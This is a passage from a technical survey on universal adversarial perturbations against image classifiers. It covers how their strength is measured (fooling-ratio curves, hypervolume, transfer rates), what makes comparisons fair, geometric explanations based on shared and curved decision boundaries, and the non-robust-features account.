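All the measures so far belong to one budget. To see how the effect grows with size, write R(ξ) for the fooling ratio at budget ξ and plot it over a range of budgets. One can then read off the smallest budget that reaches a chosen ratio q:

ξ(q) = min { ξ : R(ξ) ≥ q }

Research on input-specific attacks commonly uses q = 50%. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that the median perturbation size an attack needs is the budget at which half its attempts succeed. They object that neither this median nor the success rate at a single budget shows whether more attempts succeed as the budget grows. If an input-specific attack's success rate stays at 55% however large the perturbation, its code probably has a bug.

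In the two-label linear model of the previous section, a universal perturbation can change at most half the labels, however large it is. No size is enough to change 60% of them, so ξ(0.6) does not exist.

In general, the curve for input-specific attacks is a ceiling for the universal one. If a pattern of size ξ changes the label of x, then the minimal perturbation r(x), the smallest change that does so, cannot be larger than ξ. Hence

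R(ξ) ≤ share of inputs with ‖r(x)‖ ≤ ξ

under the same norm, and the gap between the two sides is the price of using one pattern for every input. If the scores in the linear model are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a pattern that raises every score by s changes a share s/2 of the labels, while choosing the sign for each input changes a share s, so the price is half the success rate at every s up to 1. For deep networks both sides are estimates. An attack may miss the smallest perturbation for an image, which makes the measured ceiling too low, and a weak algorithm for universal perturbations makes the measured gap too wide.

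There are two ways to draw R(ξ), and papers should state which one they used. An experimenter can compute v once and scale it up, which describes that particular pattern, or compute a new v at every budget, which describes the model's vulnerability to the algorithm. If v is recomputed, the best possible ratio never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget still permits every smaller pattern. The ratio for a scaled pattern can fall in a deep network, because an image that leaves its label's region along a straight line may re-enter it further along. This can't happen in a linear classifier, where each label's region is convex.

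Results at a single budget can also mislead, because one model or attack can be stronger than another at one budget and weaker at a different one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) re-ranked defended models at budgets beyond the reference budget of RobustBench, a public ranking of such models. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, 17 models moved by at least five places, and on ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten models moved by at least two.

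The area under a curve avoids choosing a budget. Let ρ(ε) be the model's accuracy when an attack has budget ε, so that a stronger attack leaves a smaller area beneath ρ. AttackBench turns the area into a score for the attack by comparing it with the best result of a whole pool of attacks, where "best" means taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any of them found. Scionis and colleagues write the score as

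( ρ(0)·ε₀ − area for this attack ) / ( ρ(0)·ε₀ − area for the best of the pool )

where ε₀ is the budget at which the best of the pool brings accuracy to zero. If clean accuracy is 0.8, ε₀ is 10, and the areas are 4 and 2, the attack scores (8 − 4)/(8 − 2) = 0.67. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends this kind of score for checking whether a robustness test can be trusted, since a high accuracy under attack may come from a strong model or from a weak attack.

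An attack's score is relative to the pool it is compared with, so a better attack discovered later would lower the scores of existing ones. Applying the score to universal perturbations would require a pool of universal perturbations, because otherwise a pattern would score lower just for not being tailored to each image. The curve would also have to end at a fixed budget, since universal patterns may never reduce accuracy to zero.

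### The adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, combine the two ideas of the last pages, confidence and a range of budgets, in a measure they call the adversarial hypervolume. For one image, the frontier F(z) is the lowest margin that any perturbation of size z can produce, with negative margins counted as zero:

F(z) = min over ‖δ‖ = z of max( 0, M(x + δ) )

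The hypervolume is the area under F from zero to the maximum budget ε, averaged over the test images. A robust model stays confident for longer, so its hypervolume is larger. (The name comes from optimisation with several goals at once; here there are two, a small perturbation and a low margin, and the volume is an ordinary area.)

Guo and colleagues estimate it by dividing the budget into N equal steps, running a version of projected gradient descent at each step, and adding up the remaining margins. If four steps leave margins of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the budget axis runs from 0 to 1, the estimate is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.25. They show that the error from using steps shrinks in proportion to 1/N, provided F has no sudden jumps and the attack finds the lowest margin. The second assumption is weaker, because a poor attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Their experiments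 used ten steps.

Hypervolume can distinguish between models with nearly the same accuracy under attack. Over ten random seeds, a ResNet-18 that Guo and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 76.35% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and a hypervolume of 0.72, while an earlier ResNet-18 had 76.34% and 0.59. But hypervolume can also rise when accuracy falls. When they left synthetic images out of their training data, accuracy under ℓ∞ attack dropped from 54.7% to 40.8%, while hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They attribute this to overconfidence, since the network was wrong more often but more confident when it was right. Overconfidence may also explain another of their results, in which a network with 72.4% accuracy under attack had a lower hypervolume (0.43) than one with 54.7% (0.46). Ranking models by hypervolume therefore partly ranks them by confidence, and Guo and colleagues conclude that both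 hypervolume and accuracy are needed.

As it stands, the hypervolume scores a model and not a perturbation. The minimum in F allows a fresh worst case for every image and every budget, so no single pattern v appears anywhere in the result. One can turn it into a measure of v by dropping the minimum and following one direction:

H(v) = (1/ε) ∫₀^ε (1/n) Σᵢ max( 0, M(xᵢ + z·v/‖v‖) ) dz

A lower H(v) means a stronger perturbation. Suppose two images, A and B, have clean margins of 0.6 and 0.5. At four equal steps along v, A's margin is 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, while B's is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 because v happens to push B away from the boundary. The averages are 0.15 and 0.75, so H(v) = 0.45. A perturbation tailored to B would instead lower its margin to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's hypervolume would be (0.15 + 0.25)/2 = 0.20. With no perturbation, the score is the average clean margin, 0.55,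 so v removes 0.10 of the 0.35 that tailored perturbations could remove.

This quantity differs from the one Guo and colleagues tested. It is sound for comparing several patterns on the same model and images. In comparisons between models, overconfidence would distort it just as it distorted the original, so a curve of fooling ratios is safer.

### Transfer and its denominators

A perturbation's transfer rate to a second model depends on which images go into the denominator. In the example, v changed the labels of 600 of 1,000 images on the source model. Suppose it changes the labels of 300 images on the target model, and 240 of these are among the 600. The transfer rate is 300/1,000 = 30% over all images, or 240/600 = 40% over the images whose labels changed on the source model.

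An attacker who uses the perturbation without first checking it on the source model should expect a 30% success rate. The 40% measures how often success on the source model carries over to the target model, and it can be high even for a weak perturbation. For example, a pattern that fooled the source on only ten images and the target on eight of those ten would have a transfer rate of 80%. Park and colleagues chose the narrower denominator because they wanted to compare universal perturbations with ordinary ones, which differ in strength on the source. They counted only images that the source got wrong after the attack and whose label was not already the target label.

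Of the 600 images that fooled the source model, 240 (40%) also fooled the target. If the two models' failures were unrelated, we would expect about 600 × 0.3 = 180, because 30% of all the images fooled the target. Of the 400 images that did not fool the source, only 60 (15%) fooled the target. The failures are therefore correlated, but this doesn't prove that both models are sensitive to the pattern. Some photographs are ambiguous and lie close to a decision boundary in any model, so almost any disturbance might change both models' predictions.

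Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, count only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. This avoids counting errors the models already made as transfer. However, these images are probably easier than average, and adding one poor model to the comparison changes the test set for all the others.

They also divide the transfer rate by the success rate of the same attack computed directly on the target. If a direct attack fools the target on 90% of images, a transfer rate of 30% becomes 30/90 = 33%. The correction matters most for resistant targets. In one of their tests, perturbations from a robustly trained transformer fooled a robustly trained ResNet-50 on 7.4% of images, but direct attacks fooled it on only 32.2%, so the normalised rate was 23%. Both rates are useful because the raw rate gives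 the risk and the normalised rate comes closer to measuring what the models have in common.

### What a fair comparison needs

The test images must be new to the attacker, so they cannot include images from the base set. They also cannot be used to choose between perturbations. An experimenter who computes ten universal perturbations and reports only the best one must select it using a separate set of images.

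The perturbations being compared must obey the same limit under the same norm. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Petrov and Hospedales, 2019) compared attacks with different built-in limits by clipping all the results to a common ℓ∞ bound, and added a measure of visual similarity. It must also be possible to store the perturbed image as a file. Ordinary image formats store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a change of 0.4 to a pixel disappears when the attacker saves the image. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several evaluations did not save images before testing them, and they recommend always doing so.

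Comparing attacks at equal effort is harder than comparing them at equal perturbation size. Cinà and colleagues count each forward or backward pass through the model as a query and give every attack the same number. Counting iterations isn't enough, because a simple attack makes two queries per iteration while one that restarts or tunes itself makes many more. In their tests of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, they found five programming errors and inconsistent results between implementations of the same attack. Suya and colleagues prefer equal running time, arguing that real attackers care how long an attack takes. They also found papers that compared a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who knew less. When they gave the older methods the same knowledge, some of the claimed improvements disappeared.

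For universal perturbations, effort includes the size of the base set, which can change how methods rank. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* reports fooling ratios, averaged over five networks, for perturbations computed on AlexNet. With a large base set, a batch version of projected gradient descent scored higher than the summed-gradient method, 61.5% to 60.7%. With only 500 images, the summed-gradient method scored higher, 52.5% to 51.7%. Both differences are small, and either could be due to chance.

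Two papers that both report results on "ResNet-50" may have attacked different versions of the network. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that a standard software library now offers newer weights for its ResNet models, which were trained with more varied images and are harder to attack.

A random-noise baseline shows how much of a perturbation's effect comes from its pattern and how much from its size. The noise should be as large as the norm constraint allows, which for ℓ∞ means moving every value up or down by ξ at random. In the worked example, the pattern would account for most of the 60% if such noise changed 50 labels, but for little of it if the noise changed 500.

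This baseline would help with a dispute about transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 is too large, because a perturbation of that size may spoil the picture for any model without exploiting a shared weakness. They used seven attacks to create perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50, then tested them on three other networks. The best average transfer rate was 71.9% at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255, where the attack still fooled the ResNet-50 on 96.4% of images. When the attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, the best average at 16/255 was 11.7%.

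These figures show that a headline rate depends on the protocol. They are weaker evidence for the explanation, because even a perturbation along a direction the models share must reach a certain size before it crosses another model's boundary. Plain projected gradient descent had the same ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and transferred on only 6.2% of images, so size alone cannot have produced the 71.9%. The best attack may still have degraded the images in a way the norm does not measure.

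The choice of source model can matter more than the choice of attack. In the same experiments, plain projected gradient descent reached an average of 78.5% on four ordinary networks when the source was a transformer trained to resist attacks. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by letting a simulated attacker choose between defended and undefended sources. The expected loss of accuracy was 12.58 points greater on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 points greater on ImageNet than when the attacker could use only undefended sources. The usual tests may therefore overstate transfer because of the budget they allow, and understate it because of the source models they use. Both critiques concern either attacks in general or transfer, and there seems to be no comparable audit of universal perturbations from 2025 or 2026.

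A measured fooling ratio varies by chance for two reasons. First, the test images are a sample, so a fooling ratio p measured on n images has a standard error of √( p(1 − p)/n ). For a ratio of 60% on 1,000 images, this is 1.5 percentage points, so another thousand images could easily give 58% or 62%. On the 50,000 test images used in 2016, it is only 0.2 points. Second, the perturbation varies with the order of the base set and the random starting point, and testing on more images does not reduce this variation. An experimenter has to run the algorithm several times with different seeds and report the spread.

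Finally, an average over images can hide large differences between classes. Suppose that 700 of the 800 correctly classified images in the example show animals and 100 show vehicles, and that the perturbation fools the classifier on 525 of the animals and 25 of the vehicles. The success rate is then 75% for animals and 25% for vehicles, but still 69% over all images. *SAIPAS* averages the class rates, which would give 50% here. The 25% rate is the relevant one for a classifier in a car that has to recognise other vehicles.

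## Shared directions at the decision boundary

Adding one fixed pattern to thousands of visibly unrelated photographs can change the labels a classifier gives them. The oldest explanation is geometric: if the classifier's decision boundary has a similar shape around all of the photographs, a perturbation that crosses it near one of them will tend to cross it near the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed this in 2016 along with the first universal perturbations, and a year later they developed it into two theorems. They analyze the minimal perturbation r(x) of each image x, measuring size in the ℓ2 norm throughout.

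### If the boundaries were unrelated

The minimal perturbation r(x) leads from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary and is perpendicular to the boundary there. Otherwise, some neighbouring point of the boundary would be closer to x. Computing r(x) for many images therefore shows the boundary's orientation near each of them.

Suppose the boundary near x is flat. A perturbation v then changes the label if its component along r(x) is at least as long as r(x) itself:

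v · r(x) ≥ ‖r(x)‖²

In a space of d dimensions, a random vector v has a component of only about ‖v‖/√d along any given line, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation to cross the decision boundary. This is also why random changes were a hundred times weaker than aimed ones in the linear model with 10,000 inputs. For ImageNet pictures, √d is about 388. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the noise has to be about 20,000 long for most images on CaffeNet, which implies a minimal perturbation of roughly 50. This is plausible, since Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured an average of 64 on the closely related AlexNet.

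If the perpendiculars at different images were also unrelated, an attacker could still add up the perpendiculars of a base set of, say, 10,000 images. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so the sum would have about a hundredth of its length (1/√10,000) along each of them, compared with 1/388 for noise. But on a new image, the sum would do no better than noise. Real universal perturbations, by contrast, lose at most 2.4 points of fooling ratio between the base set and new images.

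Universal perturbations change far more labels than random noise of the same length. At an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, while noise changed only 10%. Noise of that length has a component of only about 5 along any one direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, so the 10% are presumably images that lie unusually close to a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried three other patterns, which changed far fewer labels than the universal perturbation at comparable norms: a perturbation computed for one random image, the sum of the base set's minimal perturbations, and the average image.

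The perpendiculars may still be related even though their sum gave a poor result. In the linear model with two labels, they are all parallel, but those on opposite sides of the boundary point in opposite directions, so they cancel when added.

If decision boundaries were flat and their perpendiculars near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would need a length of about 20,000 to fool most new images. A length of 2,000 is enough, so either the boundaries curve or the perpendiculars are related. In 2016 the group argued that the perpendiculars are related, and in 2017 they emphasized curvature more.

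### How closely the perpendiculars agree

To measure the agreement, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled each r(x) to length 1, made the results the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular values. The first singular vector lies along the line where the columns have the most length in total, the second lies along the best line at right angles to the first, and so on. Each singular value measures how much of the columns lies along the corresponding line.

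For a two-label linear classifier, only one singular value differs from zero, because all the perpendiculars share one line. For random columns the values decline slowly. On CaffeNet they declined quickly, from which the group inferred that a subspace of few dimensions contains most of the perpendiculars. (A subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by combining a given set of directions.)

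They tested this by drawing a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors. It fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images that had not been used to compute those vectors, compared with 10% for random noise not restricted to the subspace and 85% for the universal perturbation. They attributed the gap between the random vector and the universal perturbation to their algorithm's search for an especially good direction, whereas a random draw gives only a typical one.

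A rough calculation suggests that 38% is about what flat boundaries would allow. If the perpendicular to a boundary lay entirely within the 100 dimensions, a random vector of length 2,000 would typically have a component of 2,000/√100 = 200 along it, four times the 50 needed to cross the boundary. But the vector would point away from the boundary half the time. Allowing for that and for chance variation gives about 40%. The close match is partly luck, because the perpendiculars lie only partly in the subspace and each image has boundaries with many labels.

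*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found a similar pattern on MNIST, where most one-step gradient perturbations for individual digits lay in the span of the first few singular vectors. In models trained to resist attacks, the perturbations had no such shared direction. This fits the idea that universal perturbations depend on shared directions, though such training also changes a network in other ways.

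### The theorem for flat boundaries

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked what length guarantees that a universal perturbation exists if the perpendiculars share a subspace. They simplified the problem by scaling distances so that every minimal perturbation r(x) has length 1. The results below are in multiples of that length.

Let S be a subspace of m dimensions, and suppose that the part of r(x) inside S has a length of at least 1 − η for almost every image. (The paper writes ξ for η.) Suppose also that the boundary near each image is flat, or bends no further away than a flat one would, out to a distance

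ρ = √(em) / ( δ(1 − η) )

where e is 2.718 and δ is the share of images that may escape. The theorem then guarantees a universal direction of length at most ρ. For at least 1 − δ of the images, either adding or subtracting the vector changes the label.

The proof draws v at random from all vectors in S of length ρ. For any one image x, v has a component of at least 1 along either r(x) or −r(x) with probability at least 1 − δ. A random v therefore works, on average, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, so some v must work on at least that fraction.

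The theorem applies to linear classifiers. With L labels, every perpendicular is a difference between two labels' weight vectors, and these differences span at most L − 1 dimensions. With η = 0 and δ = 0.2, the guaranteed length is about 25 for 10 labels (m = 9) and about 261 for 1,000 labels (m = 999).

The second figure should be compared with about 3,200, which the theorem's formula gives for random noise on ImageNet when m = d. By that comparison, the shared subspace shortens the perturbation about twelvefold. The improvement looks slight against √d, which is 388, only because √d leaves out the formula's factor of √e/δ, about 8.

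Even so, the bound explains little about why ImageNet networks have short universal perturbations, although it is consistent with them. CaffeNet's universal perturbation was only about 40 times as long as a minimal one (2,000 against 50), while the bound is 261 times. Some of the gap comes from the proof's cautious estimate of the probabilities. Using the normal distribution instead lowers the bound to about 125 times, which is still three times too large. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues add that the perpendiculars of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are labels, which raises the bound further.

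### The theorem for curved boundaries

Now suppose the boundary bends around x, so that the region where x keeps its label lies inside a disc of radius R. The group calls this positive curvature. The disc touches the boundary at the point nearest x, which is one unit away. Moving from x at right angles to r(x), along either v or −v, would never cross a flat boundary, but it leaves the disc after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is about 14 when R = 100.

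Because of this curvature, v doesn't need a different sign for each image, and it doesn't need to be perpendicular to the boundary near any of them. A single vector can work on many images if their boundaries all bend around them in its direction.

The second theorem assumes a subspace S of m dimensions in which this happens. For almost every image and a share of at least 1 − β of the directions v in S, the curvature in the plane of r(x) and v must be at least κ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picture this as a boundary that stays inside a disc of radius 1/κ. The theorem then guarantees one fixed vector that changes the label of at least 1 − δ − β of the images, with a length of at most

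√( 2 log(2/δ) / m ) / κ + 1/√κ

where log is the natural logarithm. (The paper's definition of the curved model has an inequality the wrong way round, but the proof uses the right one.)

The term 1/√κ is, up to a constant, the distance at which a vector perpendicular to r(x) leaves the disc. The other term accounts for the chance that a randomly drawn v points partly away from the nearest boundary point. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Extra dimensions therefore help the attacker here, provided the boundary stays curved in all of them, whereas they weaken the guarantee for flat boundaries.

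With m = 100, δ = 0.1 and κ = 1, the formula gives a length of about 1.2, hardly more than the minimal perturbation. This is an extreme case because the boundary would have to surround the image at the same distance in every direction considered, and a sharper bend would bring it closer to the image than its supposed nearest point. With κ = 0.01, the length is about 34. The bound for flat boundaries with 1,000 labels would be about 521 at the same δ.

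The figure of 34 is close to the value of about 40 observed on CaffeNet, so even slight curvature could explain universal perturbations of realistic size. This agreement does not confirm the theorem, because the group measured average curvature on a much smaller network.

"Shared" also has a different meaning in each theorem. The theorem for flat boundaries requires their perpendiculars to be related, while the one for curved boundaries requires only that the boundaries bend in the same directions, regardless of their perpendiculars. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues caution that neither theorem generalises the other.

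### The curvature experiment

To find out whether real networks have such a subspace, the group used LeNet, a small early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They built the subspace from 100 training images:

1. For each image, find the nearest point of the decision boundary, x + r(x).
2. At that point, compute the second derivatives of the difference between the two competing labels' scores, and keep only the part that lies along the boundary. The result is a matrix that describes how the boundary bends.
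3. Average the 100 matrices.
4. Take the m directions in which the average matrix shows the strongest positive curvature.

They then measured the curvature around 1,000 new images, in random directions drawn from the subspace. The average curvature was strongly positive as long as m was small.

Next they used random vectors from the subspace as perturbations, scaling each to a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. By the √d rule, this is about 11 times the length of the minimal perturbation. With small m, these vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new images. The iterative algorithm achieved a comparable fooling rate, but according to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues it needed at least 2,000 images, compared with 100 for the subspace method.

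Random vectors from the subspace of perpendiculars did not reach such high fooling ratios in the same test. This comparison is the best evidence that curvature matters in addition to the correlation between perpendiculars, since both kinds of vector were drawn at random from a subspace.

The group plotted slices through CaffeNet's decision boundary in the plane of r(x) and a universal perturbation. The boundary curved strongly around the images, even though the iterative algorithm that produced the perturbation does not use curvature. In slices along random directions, the boundary was nearly flat. Strongly curved directions are therefore rare, which would explain why noise seldom aligns with them.

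### Why retraining helped so little

A subspace with many usable directions would also explain why VGG-F stayed vulnerable after Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained it on ten universal perturbations. They made five more passes through the data, adding one of the ten to about half the images, and the fooling ratio fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

According to the 2017 analysis, the retrained network may resist some directions in the curved subspace while others still work. Ten patterns span at most ten dimensions, so if the subspace has a hundred, at least ninety dimensions remain. An attacker could easily find a direction in those, because almost any random draw was effective in the LeNet experiment. The draws also gave very different patterns, with normalised inner products below 0.1, as on GoogLeNet.

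The later rounds of retraining fit this explanation less well. The fooling ratio rose to 80.0% after the second round and never fell below 76.2% in further rounds. If each round had removed ten directions for good, the ratio should have kept falling. Retraining on new patterns may have undone the effect of earlier rounds, or the network may have developed new curved directions. Measuring VGG-F's subspace before and after each round could show which happened, but the group measured curvature only on other networks. The retraining also used an ℓ∞ budget, while both theorems use ℓ2.

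### What else the curved directions do

The 2017 analysis concludes that a robust classifier would have to suppress the shared curved directions. Jetley and colleagues studied what a network would lose if it suppressed them. They adapted the curvature method to find separate directions for each class and applied it to several convolutional networks trained on small images.

In one CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting a faint striped pattern made the network classify pictures of other things as frogs. Another pattern made it classify frogs as something else. Moving images along flat directions barely changed the scores, even over long distances. On these networks, moving along a positively curved direction generally sent images towards one particular class, which would explain why universal perturbations favour a few dominant labels. LeNet's 85% can be compared with the 90% of labels that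 would change if a vector sent every image to the same one of ten equally common labels.

Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along selected directions. In many cases, a relatively small number of strongly curved directions preserved most of the network's accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed little. If the network relies on the same directions to classify ordinary images, suppressing them must lower its accuracy. This is consistent with the results of Shafahi and colleagues, whose AlexNet was less accurate on clean images after they hardened it against universal attacks.

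Removing only some of the directions gives little protection. In another test, Jetley and colleagues shrank ImageNet images from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet. Accuracy fell slightly, from 57.75% to 55.80%, and perturbations computed for the original network fooled it on only 32.75% of images, instead of 100%. But making the perturbations three times longer raised this share to 88.95%. The test shows that a defence can look effective only because the attacker used the smallest possible perturbation, though it is not direct evidence about universal perturbations, because each one was tailored to a single image.

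One of their results weakens the case for curvature as a separate cause. They took the singular vectors of a collection of minimal perturbations, essentially the 2016 method, instead of computing second derivatives. Keeping these directions preserved accuracy much as keeping the curved ones did, so the two methods seem to find largely the same directions. On LeNet, however, random vectors from the curved subspace were better at fooling the network. The minimal perturbations may reveal which directions matter, while curvature may explain why one vector can work in those directions without a change of sign.

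### A recent test of the curvature claim

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundary curvature in two larger networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, also trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 images, they found the closest boundary point, then the closest in a direction at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 directions. They did not look for directions that different images share.

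The decision boundary was close in many of these directions. A step of length 0.25 in the first direction reduced a normally trained network's accuracy from 95% to about 2%, and an equal step in the tenth still reduced it to about 10%. Each image therefore has many vulnerable directions, so different images could easily share some.

The curvature results give less support to the idea that boundaries generally bend around images. At every boundary point that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved positively in some directions and negatively in others. In normally trained networks, the average curvature near images tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away from the image. This is consistent with the 2017 result, which concerns a few directions selected for their positive curvature, but it means that positive curvature is not typical of the directions in which the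 boundary is nearest.

Paiton and colleagues also criticise the formulas that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group used for curvature. They tested several on spheres, where the correct curvature is one divided by the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by a factor of more than a million in the worst case. It fails because it does not scale the gradient to length 1 before using it to separate directions along the boundary from the direction across it.

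It is unclear whether this error affected the LeNet experiment. The 2017 analysis describes the separation correctly in words but does not give its formula, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier curvatures may have been right for the cases studied. An older formula that does scale the gradient was also slightly off in their test, but its error on each sphere is exactly what one extra curvature of zero would produce, which would not affect a search for the most curved directions. The 85% fooling ratio does not depend on the formula, so if the curvature values were wrong, the experiment would still have found a subspace of effective universal perturbations, but the explanation of why they work would be in doubt.

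The new measurements support a link between curvature and vulnerability. In both architectures, training on perturbed images made the boundary flatter and moved it further from the images. The training method mattered more than the architecture. Because the distance and the curvature changed together, the comparison cannot show how much of the added robustness came from flattening.

### Gaps between the theorems and the evidence

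The theorem for curved boundaries requires its condition to hold for almost every image, but the LeNet experiment measured only average curvature. If the curvature were 3 around half the images and −1 around the rest, the average would be 1, but the theorem would not apply to the second half. The condition also has to hold out to the length of the perturbation, which curvature at one boundary point does not guarantee. The high fooling ratio suggests that the boundaries were favourable for most images, but the experiment did not establish that the theorem's conditions held.

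In many networks, the curvature of the decision boundary can only be approximated. Jetley and colleagues point out that a network built from piecewise-linear units has a boundary made of flat pieces joined at edges, so its curvature is zero on the pieces and undefined where they meet. Researchers estimate curvature by comparing gradients at nearby points, which in effect smooths the boundary. Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with smooth units.

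Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the conditions of the curvature theorem are hard to verify because they refer to the exact nearest boundary point. They replace them with conditions on the gradient, which one can estimate from samples. For a classifier with two labels, they ask how much of the gradient's direction lies inside a chosen subspace V. Let s be the share of the gradient directions' total variance that V captures, where V consists of the k directions that capture the most. The part of a gradient's direction inside V then has a length of at least α for all but a share

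(1 − s) / (1 − α²)

of the inputs. If V captures 75% of the variance and α is 0.5, the exceptions are at most 0.25/0.75, or a third. For the other two-thirds, an attacker confined to V has at least half the gradient's strength to work with, so a perturbation about twice as long would do the same job if the boundary were nearly flat.

Dohmatob and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the fooling ratio. The bound also depends on how close the inputs are to the boundary. It matched their experiments well, but these used synthetic data and the simple task of telling 0s from 8s in MNIST. The theory also lets the attacker choose a different vector from V for each input. If V has one dimension, these vectors all lie along a universal direction, but if it has 100, the requirement is much weaker than having one fixed perturbation.

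They also prove a result that does not assume a shared subspace. If the inputs with one label fill a bounded region evenly, almost any random vector of about 1/√d of a typical input's length will push nearly all of them out, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. For ImageNet pictures, which have an average length of about 50,000, the vector's length would be around 130, up to a constant. Yet random noise of length 2,000 changed only 10% of CaffeNet's labels. Natural photographs evidently do not fill their regions evenly, so this theorem cannot explain CaffeNet's universal perturbations.

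Most of the direct evidence for shared curvature comes from small convolutional networks. On ImageNet, the 2017 analysis shows slices through the boundary, and Jetley and colleagues used only singular vectors, which they computed on reduced images because of memory limits. There seem to be no measurements of shared curvature in transformers or in today's large vision models. The 2026 study is the closest recent test, but its directions differ from image to image.

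Even if the geometry holds in larger networks, it does not explain why boundaries around unrelated photographs share directions. Both 2017 theorems assume that the subspace exists. The results of Jetley and colleagues suggest that training creates it, because the network learns to recognise classes by a limited set of patterns. The network's layers might also amplify certain patterns regardless of what the picture shows. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses this idea to construct universal perturbations from the singular vectors of those layers.

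## What a universal perturbation contains

If the decision boundary bends the same way around many photographs, one vector can push almost all of them across it, but this doesn't explain what the network detects in that vector. Another explanation is that the perturbation contains patterns the network treats as evidence for a class, so adding it to any photograph has much the same effect as adding a faint object of that class. This idea grew out of work on ordinary perturbations, which an attacker computes for one image at a time.

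### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced ordinary adversarial perturbations to patterns in the data that help predict the right label but are easy to reverse. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier relies on any pattern that helps, whether or not people can see it.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

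E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ξ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. If f averages 0.1 on inputs with one label and −0.1 on inputs with the other, it is useful, with ρ = 0.1. But if a perturbation within the budget can shift f by 3, the worst-case average is 0.1 − 3 = −2.9, and the feature then indicates the wrong label.

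### Training on wrong labels

To find out whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Take a training image and pick a target label at random.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network give the image that label.
3. Store the perturbed image under the target label, so that a picture of a dog may enter the new training set as a "cat".
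4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network reached a test accuracy of 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a restricted version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for networks trained on the original images. The visible content of the relabelled images was unrelated to their labels, so the perturbations must have supplied most of what the network learned.

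In a harder version, the target label depended on the correct one, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". A network could then predict the training labels perfectly from the visible content, but it would mislabel real photographs, calling every dog a cat. Test accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

One objection was that the new network might just be copying the old one, as a small model does when it trains on a larger model's answers. In the published exchange over *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. If it copies useful features, it is doing what they originally claimed.

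They do not claim that every perturbation works this way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that did not fool other models and were not useful for training a new network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. A universal perturbation could be either kind, so researchers had to test universal perturbations separately.

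### Which input the network responds to

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, compared the network's response to a perturbed image with its responses to the image and the perturbation separately. They gave the network the image a, then the perturbation b by itself, and then the sum c = a + b. They wrote the three resulting lists of logits as L_a, L_b and L_c, and computed the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and those of each part:

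r(L_a, L_c) = cov(L_a, L_c) / (σ_a · σ_c)

Here cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation of a list of logits. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and the part with the higher correlation is dominant.

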